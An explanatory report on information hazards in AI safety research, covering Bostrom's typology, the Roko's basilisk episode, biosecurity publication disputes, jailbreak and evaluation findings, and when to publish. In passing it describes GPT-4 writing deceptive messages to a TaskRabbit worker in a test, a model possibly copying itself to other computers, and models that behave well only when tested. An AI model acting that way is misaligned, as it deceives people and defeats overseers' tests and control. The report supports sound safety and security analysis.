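# Information hazards in AI safety research and the demand for security expertise

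## What an information hazard is and how AI safety researchers came to use the term

An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus helps people make vaccines, but it would also help someone make the virus. Researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, face the same difficulty with their own results. They test whether AI systems can assist with weapons or break into computer networks, look for flaws in safeguards, and sometimes find a method that would help others build more powerful AI systems. If they publish a finding, colleagues can check it and build on it, but so can anyone else. If they hold it back, someone has to keep it from leaking, which is one reason AI safety groups look for security specialists.

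### Bostrom's definition

The term "information hazard" comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, who had drafted a paper on the subject by 2009. The published version, *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), defines it as a risk that comes from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that "may cause harm or ...".

The definition is broader than it looks. "Potential dissemination" includes unpublished results, so a file on a researcher's laptop can already pose a hazard. The information may cause harm directly or enable someone to cause it. Because the definition requires only a risk of harm, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe, as the research group Convergence Analysis explains in a plain guide to the concept. The guide recommends the weaker phrase "potential information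 hazard" when someone has no specific reason to expect harm and merely thinks the possibility worth bearing in mind, since otherwise the label would apply to all of biology. In everyday use, people apply the term to the information itself, as does the glossary of LessWrong, a discussion site that played a large part in the term's history. This looser usage is harmless as long as one remembers that the term doesn't indicate how likely or severe the harm is.

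Bostrom excluded false information from his subject because the ways it hurts people are mostly obvious. He also declined to weigh the harms he listed against the benefits of knowledge, or to estimate how common and serious they are, and he wrote that anyone who wanted policy conclusions would have to address those questions first. Showing that a finding is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense therefore does not settle whether to withhold it.

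Bostrom's closing discussion expresses reservations about secrecy. He thought the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of the information may far outweigh its costs. When a response is needed, people can put less effort into discovering certain things, which requires no censorship, or release more information if the danger comes from having only part of it. He added that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on officials whose status depends on access to secrets. He also suggested that an information hazard could itself be a reason to defend almost unlimited freedom of inquiry, since every convenient exception could weaken the fragile norm of truthful reporting.

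### Data, ideas, attention, enemies and competitors

Bostrom classified information hazards in two ways, by the form in which the information travels and by its effect. A data hazard comes from specific, detailed material, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb, for example, may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs to work out the rest. Sometimes a demonstration is enough, because once one country has exploded a nuclear bomb, every other country knows that the attempt can succeed.

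An attention hazard can arise even when the data and ideas are already public. An attacker has many possible methods and must search for a good one. If defenders talk mainly about engineered viruses, they show him where to look, and the better they are at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more their discussions help him. Bostrom concluded that another article may still do harm even if its information is already in the open literature. He also noted that clumsy suppression draws attention, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden information is valuable. Attention hazards are the most awkward kind for safety researchers, because their job is largely to point out weaknesses.

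Among the hazards sorted by effect, the enemy hazard is familiar from national security. An opponent learns something and becomes more dangerous. In Bostrom's examples, a country can bring this on itself when its laboratories invent a weapon, spies or leaks carry the design abroad, and its soldiers face that weapon in the next war. He suggested that the United States might do well not to push the development of electromagnetic-pulse weapons, because it relies so heavily on electronics that it has more to lose from them than its adversaries do. A competitiveness hazard requires no ill will, as when a rival job applicant knows more and gets the job. Companies face this hazard constantly, and Bostrom treated the loss of intellectual property, through reverse engineering or the poaching of staff, as a special case.

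Bostrom's discussion of military technology raises a possibility that is closely relevant to AI. A country far ahead of its rivals may be unable to keep secret more than about one generation of technology beyond what they already have. Faster research would then extend its lead only briefly while moving both sides towards more destructive weapons, and the country might be safer if it advanced only as fast as it needed to keep an acceptable lead. Bostrom gave no evidence on how fast military secrets leak, but if this is right, deciding what to research matters as much as deciding what to publish.

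The rest of the typology includes bad role models, spoiled film endings, damaged social norms, collapsing insurance markets and computer system failures. It also includes the "development hazard", in which progress in a field creates dangerous abilities regardless of who the current rivals are. Advanced AI falls mainly under this last category.

### The dispute over Roko's basilisk

Most of the vocabulary reached AI safety through LessWrong, a community blog founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and it brought an unfortunate association with an argument called Roko's basilisk. A user named Roko posted the argument in July 2010, between Bostrom's draft and the published paper, and it was later named after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. LessWrong's history of the affair, *Roko's basilisk*, sets out the reasoning.

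Roko started from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Yudkowsky had proposed a decision theory under which two players who can accurately predict each other will cooperate without any contact, because each takes into account that their choices are correlated. Roko saw that the same reasoning seems to permit threats across time. If a person living now can predict how a future AI will decide, the AI's disposition to punish her for not helping could influence her before the AI exists. A benevolent AI would want to exist sooner so that it could do more good, and it might therefore commit itself to punishing people who had known of the dangers facing humanity and had not given all they could to reduce them. It would single out those who had thought about the argument,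 since they were best placed to predict the AI's behavior. Reading the post would thus put the reader at risk. Roko meant this as a reason never to build an AI of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

Other users mostly rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, it gains nothing by spending resources to punish past decisions. The decision theories in question also require the two parties to share a great deal of knowledge, and Yudkowsky later wrote that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to set themselves up for such blackmail even if they tried.

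At the time, however, he posted an angry comment in capital letters, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the topic for several years. His comment said that the post might give people nightmares (Roko had reported that one person was already having them) and that it might give some future superintelligence a motive to carry out threats. He later explained that he had never thought Roko's own scenario was correct, but had worried about all its possible variants. He also said he was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea dangerous to anyone who heard it had promptly posted it publicly. The original comment reads as more alarmed than the explanation, though the two are compatible.

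The ban failed because outside websites took up the subject, and several inferred from the deletion that LessWrong's users believed the argument. The ban also made it hard for those users to correct this. By 2014 *Slate* was calling the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. The episode is a clear example of Bostrom's point about clumsy suppression. This account comes from LessWrong itself, and its claim that few users took the basilisk seriously rests on users' comments. Critics who claimed otherwise had cited only the moderation as evidence.

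The episode mattered to the term's history because it introduced many people to "infohazard" as a word for a faintly occult thought that hurts whoever thinks it.

### Biosecurity and the move to alignment research

Biologists and security analysts were meanwhile using the term for something more ordinary. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018; journal issue 2019) adopted Bostrom's definition and argued that the main security concern in biology was shifting from materials, such as vials of virus, to information. The article came from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and a health-security centre at Johns Hopkins University. Its cases show nearly every difficulty that AI researchers later met.

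In 2001 an Australian group that wanted to control mouse populations added an immune-system gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and found that the modified virus killed vaccinated mice. Critics of publication feared that someone could apply the same method to smallpox. Defenders replied that other laboratories might otherwise produce the same result by accident and be unprepared for it, and some experts thought the paper had helped by prompting work on smallpox drugs. Ten years later the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made a lethal bird flu contagious in a mammal model. An American advisory board recommended against publication, but the work was already done and an audience had heard about it. As Lewis and colleagues pointed out, secrecy at such a late stage can draw attention to what it is meant to conceal. The scientists who favoured publication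 wanted health agencies to know which mutations to watch for, and the dispute remains largely unresolved.

In the 2013 case of botulinum toxin H, by contrast, secrecy caused the problem. The discoverers reported a new form of the toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and the journal allowed them to withhold the genetic sequence until a treatment existed. This seemingly responsible decision reduced the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. It also kept an error hidden until other groups received samples and their tests contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

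Lewis and colleagues concluded from these cases that a simple scale from openness to secrecy is a poor guide, because the danger of a finding depends partly on who might read it. If the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, an easily discovered hazard can be shared fairly freely, since they either know it already or soon will. Publishing even an easy discovery can be risky when the adversaries are many and unskilled, because it may give them something they could not have worked out alone. They compared a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest missing piece is the most hazardous to reveal, and that piece may be a technique or practical know-how rather than an experimental result. They advised anticipating hazards before the work starts, estimating how much a finding would help good and bad actors respectively, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad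 ones.

Researchers in that field still use the term this way. A 2024 article, *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, warns researchers who find gaps in the software that screens synthetic DNA orders against making a dangerous organism to prove the gaps exist. Part of its reasoning is that a working demonstration can add to the information hazard that the theoretical flaw already poses.

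Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, could draw on both traditions, the basilisk and the bird flu. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and the London company Conjecture later wrote secrecy policies, and a 2019 call for people to take up careers in information security came from the same wider community. Their chief worry was the capability insight, a finding that would help others build more powerful AI systems, whatever its discoverer's purpose. Biosecurity experts usually fear a malicious reader, but a well-meaning engineer at a rival company can do damage with a capability insight by using it to build a stronger system before anyone knows how to make it safe. In Bostrom's terms, that is more a development hazard than an enemy hazard. It is also much harder to contain, because the finding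 has to be kept from every competent engineer rather than from a few criminals.

### Three meanings of one word

Yudkowsky came to regret that "infohazard" was used for two different kinds of information. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* he proposed reserving the word for information that people would rather not hear for their own sake. His standard example is the ending of a novel one is halfway through. He contrasted this with a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing the method would not hurt the average person, who might even profit by selling it, but society would much rather nobody knew it than everybody did. A commenter suggested "outfohazard" for this second kind of information, but Yudkowsky kept misremembering the word as "exfohazard" and settled on that.

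The new word has found some use among alignment researchers, but another commenter objected that people in biodefence already use "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense, and that the meaning "harms the knower" is uncommon outside a small circle. Convergence Analysis likewise treats harm to the knower as a subset of information hazards, which it suggests calling "knowledge hazards", and regards the narrow use of the general term as a mistake. They seem to be right about the history, since Bostrom's definition came first and plainly covers both meanings. Yudkowsky's practical complaint still has force, because a word that reminds people of the basilisk is a poor choice for persuading an engineer to encrypt a file.

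A third meaning comes from the ethics of language models. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a survey written mostly at DeepMind, uses "Information Hazards" as the title of one of its six areas of risk. It uses the term for the risk that a model may repeat private data from its training text or correctly infer something sensitive about a person. Both cases technically fit Bostrom's definition, since the information is true and can do harm. But the model reveals this information during ordinary use, and it is mostly up to developers to prevent that, by redacting the training data or adopting training methods that protect privacy. The survey puts the use of models to help produce weapons or attack computers under a separate heading, "Malicious Uses". A literature search for "information hazards" and "language models" will therefore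 find much more about leaked personal data, such as telephone numbers, than about dangerous research.

From here on, this report uses "information hazard" to mean true information that could harm other people once it spreads, either because someone misuses it or because it speeds up the development of a dangerous technology. This is the kind of information that AI safety groups have reason to protect.

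### Trade secrets, classified documents and embarrassing facts

Organisations keep many secrets that are not information hazards in this narrower sense, which covers only information whose disclosure would harm people outside the organisation. A trade secret earns its owner money because competitors lack it. If it gets out, the owner loses, while the public may well gain from cheaper products. A classified document is one to which a government has formally restricted access, under rules that punish disclosure. Governments classify for many reasons, and much hazardous science is never classified. Lewis and colleagues cite a 1985 American policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An embarrassing fact damages somebody's reputation, often deservedly. Bostrom's full typology also covers commercial loss and embarrassment, because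 he allowed that a hazard can exist from one party's point of view, such as a burglar's risk that the police will learn his address.

A company can have several reasons to withhold a single document. Suppose an AI company's staff write a report on how they got a model to give useful help with a pathogen. The prompts that worked are an information hazard, and the description of how the company trained the model is a trade secret. If the staff released the model before they noticed the problem, the date on the report is embarrassing. If a government laboratory took part in the tests, some pages may be classified. In principle, the company could remove the prompts and still publish the date, but an outsider who is told that the report is "too dangerous to share" cannot tell which of these considerations decided the matter. Biologists have already had this argument. A commentary on the botulinum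 case, which Lewis and colleagues quote, called it unethical to impede other researchers "for personal, professional, or commercial motives".

### What security specialists protect

Information security is the work of preventing unauthorised people or programs from reading, altering or destroying information. For hazardous findings, preventing unauthorised reading matters most, but alteration and destruction matter too. For example, someone who secretly altered the results of a safety test could make a dangerous model look harmless.

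Security specialists usually begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and by which routes. The same file may need very different defences under different threat models. A company may need little more than good login procedures to stop a curious stranger who guesses passwords. A foreign intelligence service might bribe an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery or wait for years, and the defences against it are expensive and slow down everybody's work. Nobody can judge how dangerous a leak would be, or how much protection is worth buying, without first identifying who would receive the information, a point Lewis and colleagues also made about readers.

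The most valuable thing that many AI companies protect is their model weights, the numbers that an AI system learns during training. There are often hundreds of billions of them or more, and together with some fairly standard software they make up the working model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for its training, and can try to remove its safeguards. Because the files are very large, a thief has to transfer a lot of data out of the company, and defenders can restrict and monitor the channels it would pass through. A hazardous finding, by contrast, may fit into one sentence, which an employee can memorize and may reveal in conversation without noticing.

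Guarding model weights is therefore a partly different job from guarding findings, although both require controls on who can open which files, and a company may well hire one team for both. That team may also have to contain AI agents, which act on a computer with some independence and might break into systems they aren't authorized to access. So an AI company's advertisement for a security engineer is, on its own, weak evidence that the company is worried about information hazards.

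## Which findings of AI safety research can cause harm

The sensitive findings of AI safety research fall into five groups: steering methods that also make models more capable, tests of dangerous abilities, flaws in safeguards, models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous, and test questions that lose their value once public. The people who could use these findings range from engineers at a rival company to a lone amateur with a grudge. A program that collects web pages can also spoil the test questions without any person being involved.

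### Alignment methods that make models more capable

The usual example of a capability insight from alignment work is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that would score well. If the raters consistently reward harmless answers, the model should give more of them. But a model that has had only its initial training on text tends to behave erratically and follow instructions badly, so training it to be helpful also makes it more usable. RLHF is only moderately expensive, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reports that many developers now use it by default.

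Side effects of this sort are known as "capability externalities". Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered them as an obstacle to joint research between countries such as the United States and China. They worried that joint work might advance AI everywhere, or might help the country that is behind to catch up. A company could have both worries about its competitors. As with any capability insight, the harm would come from well-meaning engineers who build stronger systems too soon, so the idea and the evidence that it works both need protecting. Something like RLHF can be described in a few sentences, so it is hard to see how the idea could be protected for long.

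Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal parts to work out how it produces its outputs, raises a similar concern, because understanding why a network works may help someone build a better one. The H3 paper, from December 2022, worried people because it proposed a way for language models to handle long texts with less computation. The computation grows with *n* log *n*, where *n* is the text's length, rather than with *n*² as in the standard design. The H3 team said they were inspired partly by the AI company Anthropic's work on "induction heads", the parts of a model that spot a pattern in earlier text and continue it. This is weak evidence of harm, since the team might have had the same idea without Anthropic's paper. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, a 2026 survey, mentions the more direct risk that someone could use the same tools to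 make a model better at deception or remove its safety mechanisms.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI system can do something harmful, such as help to make a weapon or attack a computer network. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, made an early case for such tests on behalf of a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They also listed four hazards of conducting and reporting them:

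- Testers may spread dangerous capabilities or speed up their development.
- Developers who see each other's results may feel pressed to cut corners on safety.
- Widely available tests may lead to models that only look safe.
- A test may do damage while it is running.

The list mixes information hazards with other problems. Damage during a test, for example, is not an information hazard, because it does not depend on anyone learning anything. When the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4, it used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that, in the extreme case, a badly managed test of whether a model can copy itself to other computers could end with the model doing so. The remedy is to contain the system, since keeping the results secret would not prevent the damage.

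Secrecy matters mostly for limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities, which can begin with a result alone. Showing that a model can help with a new kind of attack could encourage governments to invest in weapons or tools for digital oppression, even if the testers reveal nothing about their method. Shevlane and colleagues, like Bostrom, compare this to the first nuclear bombs, whose feasibility was itself a valuable secret. States and other well-funded groups are the most likely to use such a result, because an amateur can do little with only the knowledge that something works. But this result is also what policymakers most need to know.

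Someone could use a test's questions and answers to fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, and so teach it the material the test was checking for. Good questions about handling pathogens are hard to write, and a set with expert answers is in effect a short course. Testers may also have to use existing secrets. Bucknall and colleagues point out that analysts may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to it. The background documents for such a test could be more sensitive than the score.

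Findings about elicitation can also cause harm. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and further training to bring out the most a model can do. Models sometimes have abilities that nobody notices until someone prompts them in the right way. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some tasks when it wrote out its reasoning step by step. This technique requires almost no extra resources and works on existing models. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) calls such techniques "capability keys". They may be prompts, fine-tuning data or ways of linking several steps together, and they unlock unexpected abilities without substantially more computing power. Shevlane and colleagues advise the most caution with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experiments to find, because a bad actor would struggle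 to reproduce them.

The methods evaluators need to find harmful capabilities can themselves be risky to share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers have found is usually only a lower bound on what a model might do, so it calls for more reliable elicitation. The previous year's edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), warned that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system, as opposed to testing for them, could be sensitive to share. In practice the two are hard to separate. A tester who wants to know the worst a model can do has to try to make it do that, so the methods become more worth stealing as the tests become more informative.

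### Flaws in safeguards

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters that check inputs and outputs. A "jailbreak" is a way around these defences. Research on jailbreaks produces descriptions of attacks, examples of prompts that worked and comparisons of how well different models resist. These findings take the least skill to misuse, since someone with a working prompt may only need to paste it in.

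The severity varies a great deal. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a proposed measure of how well models resist jailbreaks, treats a finding as more dangerous if the attack works on many systems or is easy to repeat at scale. It also singles out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot fix copies that other people hold. A flaw in a model that runs only on the company's own computers matters less once the company has fixed it. The benchmark's guidance distinguishes releases that merely document a weakness from those that materially reduce the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. A report that a broad class of attack often succeeds would usually belong to the first group, and a collection of ready-to-use prompts to the second.

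Keeping any single jailbreak secret probably achieves little at present. The 2026 Singapore statement cites a large competition in which participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. With so many exploits to find, an attacker who lacks one can look for another. Secrecy would matter more for a general method of producing new exploits, or for a description of the defences. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives biological content policies as an example of a high-risk document that companies might show only to outside evaluators with strong security. Such a policy presumably sets out what a filter should block, so an attacker could use it to work out roughly where the gaps are.

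### Models trained to be dangerous

Safety researchers sometimes train a model to have a harmful ability in order to study it. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish work that uses off-the-shelf methods, such as ordinary fine-tuning of an existing model, from work in which producing the dangerous ability is itself a research contribution. They compare the second kind to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new properties, as in the bird flu experiment that divided biologists. They suggest that this kind of AI research may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment before it starts.

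Researchers who train a dangerous model for a study have two things to protect, the weights and the training recipe. A thief who copies the weights has a working dangerous model at once, whereas someone who reads the recipe still needs a suitable base model, some computing power and enough skill to carry out the training. If the researchers used only standard methods, hiding the recipe is almost pointless, and security effort should go into protecting the weights or deleting them when the study ends. If they invented a new method, the recipe may be the more valuable secret, because others could later apply it to stronger models.

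Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, describe a related but unusual case, in which the possible victim is the model. They see little reason to believe that any existing AI system is conscious, but think researchers might be able to build one that is before long. They argue that a team that believed it had done so should not normally publish the full technical details, because others could copy the system and mistreat it. The risk would be greater if the system also had abilities that made it profitable to copy. They oppose the global moratorium on such research that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for, partly because developers might create conscious systems by accident and would then need to know how to recognise them. They would share the most sensitive details only with vetted experts and authorities.

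### Tests that stop working once they are public

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web. If a test and its answers are online, they may end up in that text, and a model may then answer correctly because it has seen the answers before. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident and without the developer's knowledge.

Publishing a safety test can make its results misleading if models are later trained on it. A model that has learned the answers to a test of good behaviour may look safer than it is. If the test measures dangerous knowledge, the model may instead look more dangerous than it is, because it may score well on the published questions without being able to handle new ones. It has still learned those answers, so publication has also taught it a little of what the testers feared. In either case, evaluators lose a test that may have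 taken experts months to build.

Shevlane and colleagues discuss contamination under their third hazard, superficial improvements in safety. They note that a developer could also deliberately train on the tests to pass an outside audit, and compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They advise keeping some evaluations private and making sure that these do not overlap too much with training tasks. Privacy has to be fairly strict, since one participant may spoil an evaluation by posting a question on a forum.

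Some of the hazard remains when the questions are kept secret. Developers who keep only the models that pass a safety test are selecting for passing, even if no model was trained on the questions. Shevlane and colleagues warn that, over many rounds, this could lead the field to favour training methods that produce models which behave well only when tested.

### The 2026 study of novices and dual-use biology

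A recent experiment shows how several of these problems can arise in one project. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people with little biological training do work that could also help someone make a weapon. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that tests and supplies data for AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. "In silico" means that everyone worked on computers rather than in a laboratory.

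Two groups took part in the study. Ten people from backgrounds such as English literature, psychology and film answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks without them. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience worked on longer coding problems, and most did a single task, either with the models or without. The tasks came from eight sets, covering subjects such as fixing failed virology experiments and working with human pathogens, and the longest allowed 13 hours. For tasks without language models, participants could search the internet but had to avoid Google's AI summaries. For the other tasks, they could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

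After statistical adjustment, access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for an odds ratio, however, so 4.16 compares the odds of a correct answer, and accuracy itself rose somewhat more than threefold. Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores:

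| Set of questions | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |

The comparison with experts favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had up to an hour and a half. More strikingly, the models often did better alone than with novices using them. On a set of questions about molecular biology techniques, the models alone scored 0.492 and novices using them scored only 0.253, which suggests that the novices did not know when to trust the answers.

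The study has other weaknesses. Ten people did nearly all the short-answer work, and some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better than most novices at using them. The paper's most alarming figure is that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, but not reporting difficulty is weaker evidence than saying it was easy. The results also come from digital tasks and an older generation of models, from the first half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues call it an urgent open question whether the help would carry over to a laboratory.

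In an impact statement, the authors acknowledged a "barrier-lowering" attention hazard, citing Bostrom. Most people who might want a biological weapon have long lacked the expertise to make one, and the paper publicizes that a general-purpose model can supply some of it. The authors left out all operational and instructional detail and reported combined results, and participants agreed not to share the questions. They published anyway, arguing that concealment would obscure a quickly changing risk and hold back the design of safeguards, training and access controls.

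The decision seems reasonable on the whole. A would-be attacker learns from the paper that models are worth consulting, which was already widely known by 2026. Governments and developers learn roughly how large the effect is and that existing safeguards barely slowed the participants, and they could not have learned either from a general warning. The paper also reports that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score better, which is of some use to an attacker, but anyone with a chatbot could find that out by trying.

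The study also allows a partial check on the hazards that Shevlane and colleagues had listed three years earlier. Of these, contamination has the strongest support. A few participants discovered that questions from two public sets, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, were online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. For LAB-Bench, where few questions were affected, they asked participants not to look at the answers. Novices with models most clearly beat the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 0.278 against 0.211 for the best model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to working back and forth with a model, but because participants had found questions from this set online, this result most needs repeating with new questions.

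The evidence for the hazard of spreading capabilities is weaker. The researchers gave each set of questions a code name and kept most of the answers from the colleagues who collected the data, but they did so to prevent cheating and bias. These measures, the confidentiality agreement and the missing detail show that evaluators now treat such material as sensitive, but not that anyone has built a weapon or a more dangerous model with the help of a published evaluation.

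### The objection that most findings are harmless or already known

That lack of known victims is one reason some researchers think the caution has gone too far. In the LessWrong discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one participant argued that publishing does more for safety in relative terms, because very few people work on interpretability and very many work on making models stronger. Most attempts by capable people to improve training performance fail, so a result from someone who wasn't trying to improve it is unlikely to do so by luck.

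Another participant partly agreed, arguing that interpretability was harmless at the time because it did not yet reveal much. A tool that let someone see how the Go-playing program AlphaGo chooses its moves, and rewrite the method by hand, could cause harm. Understanding a network improves people's ability to align it and their ability to make it more powerful roughly in proportion, just as quantum mechanics contributed to both nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs. Researchers may not find out which use dominates until years after publication.

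The two mostly agreed about the papers that existed at the time. They disagreed about whether a really useful safety insight can come without a matching capability insight, and a handful of cases like RLHF and H3 is not enough to settle that. If the pessimist is right, researchers should be more cautious with more powerful results, and a student with a modest first paper has little to worry about.

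The other half of the objection is that attackers can already find most of the hazardous material. One test is how much a publication adds to what is already available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes this measure for AI models, defining harmful uplift as the marginal advantage a determined user gains over public documents, search engines and ordinary software. By the same measure, a research paper adds nothing if it repeats a textbook and a lot if it saves an attacker a year of experiments.

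The biology study is a reason not to apply this too casually. Participants without models had the internet and plenty of time but got only about one answer in twenty right. Much of what the models told the other participants was presumably online too. Public material can still be hard for novices to find or use because they don't know what to search for or can't tell a good source from a bad one.

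The one exception to the pattern was a long virology task, on which participants scored 0.582 without models and 0.534 with them, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, much of the models' value came from pointing people to the right document. The evidence is weak because only about 15 people did the task and the researchers had accidentally left out part of its instructions. But it fits Bostrom's argument that attention can add to a risk even when the information is public.

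Bostrom's argument is weakest when attackers already know where to look. By the time Zhang and colleagues published, researchers had been writing about language models and biological weapons for several years, and leading AI companies discussed the danger in their safety policies, so one more paper could hardly have given the idea to anyone seriously interested. Publication also alerts defenders, and drawing attention to a flaw may do more good than harm if the developer can fix it within days. The argument is strongest when a paper singles out one neglected weakness among many and nobody can fix it quickly, as with an attack on open-weight models.

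The argument is also hard to test. Bostrom offered reasoning but no measurements, and it is difficult to show that a given article did *not* give an attacker an idea. Without some limit, the argument would count against almost any public warning. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts that researchers may legitimately withhold some material, but warns that an exception for infohazards can become a cover for selective opacity. An appeal to attention alone would make a good cover because outsiders have almost no way to check it. A claim that particular prompts or a particular dataset would help an attacker is easier to test, since a trusted reviewer can compare the material with what is already public.

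## How to decide whether a finding should be published

Comparing a finding with what is already public shows how much publishing it would add, but that isn't enough to decide whether to publish. A research group also has to weigh how much the finding would help defenders and other scientists against how much it would help people who might misuse it, and it can usually estimate both only roughly.

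### A worked comparison

One can write the decision as a subtraction:

*net value of publishing = B − (ΔP × H)*

B is the benefit to defenders and to science, and H is the harm if someone misuses the finding. ΔP is how much publication raises the probability of misuse during the time before others would have found the same thing. If someone else is going to post the finding next month, ΔP is small even if misuse would do great harm.

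Suppose a group has found a general way to bypass AI safeguards. It estimates the benefit of publishing at 10 units and the harm of a serious misuse at 1,000, and it thinks each year of early publication adds 2 percentage points to the chance of such a misuse. If nobody can repair the flaw, this extra risk lasts until others would have published the method, but if developers can repair the flaw within a month, the extra risk ends with the repair.

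| Time until others would publish (all figures invented) | Added chance of misuse, no repair | Net value, no repair | Net value, repair within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.17 points | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| 6 months | 1 point | 0 | +8.3 |
| 2 years | 4 points | −30 | +8.3 |

Without a repair, the group should publish if it expects others to make the same finding within six months, and otherwise hold back. With a quick repair, the time to rediscovery hardly matters. The decision also depends heavily on the guess about harm. If a serious misuse would do 100 units of harm instead of 1,000, the break-even point moves from six months to five years, and it is easy to be wrong by a factor of ten in such a guess.

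The table treats the benefit as a lump sum, which suits a case where developers are about to release a model and need the warning now. Often, though, the benefit, like the harm, lasts only until someone else publishes the finding. Suppose defenders gain 15 units for each year of earlier access and the expected harm is 20 units a year. Publishing then loses 5 units for each year until rediscovery, so the timing affects only the size of the loss. "Someone will find it soon anyway" is therefore a good argument for publishing mainly when the benefit comes early and the harm builds up slowly. It also matters who finds it. If criminals are likely to discover the flaw themselves and keep quiet about it, secrecy mostly keeps defenders from learning about it.

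People who agree to weigh the benefits and harms of publishing a finding can still assess them differently. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, trace much of the disagreement over publication to differences in underlying beliefs. Someone who thinks secrecy gives control of AI to a few wealthy groups and nations will see that as a reason not to withhold findings. Others may want researchers to practise restraint now, even on findings that hardly need it, because they expect far more dangerous systems soon.

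### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine what determines how much publishing a finding helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. They consider what each side would have known anyway, how well each can use the finding, and whether a fix exists and can spread.

Publication tells attackers little if they can discover a finding themselves or learn it from one another, and the same is true of defenders. A warning is redundant if a technology has one obvious misuse that everybody has already thought of, but it can be very valuable if the technology has many hidden weaknesses and the paper identifies one. Unfortunately, Bostrom's attention hazard is also greatest in that case, because the paper alerts attackers to the neglected weakness too.

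Shevlane and Dafoe think a group should ignore the likelihood that another researcher will soon publish the same result, though most researchers would consider it. The group should instead ask what decision it would want the whole field to take. Otherwise ten laboratories could each publish because the other nine were about to. This rule is sensible for a field that can coordinate, but it is harder to accept for a group that knows a rival's paper is about to be published, since withholding its own would protect people for a few weeks at most. A reasonable compromise is to base ΔP on how soon attackers would find the result themselves, and to treat a rival's forthcoming paper as a reason to contact the rival.

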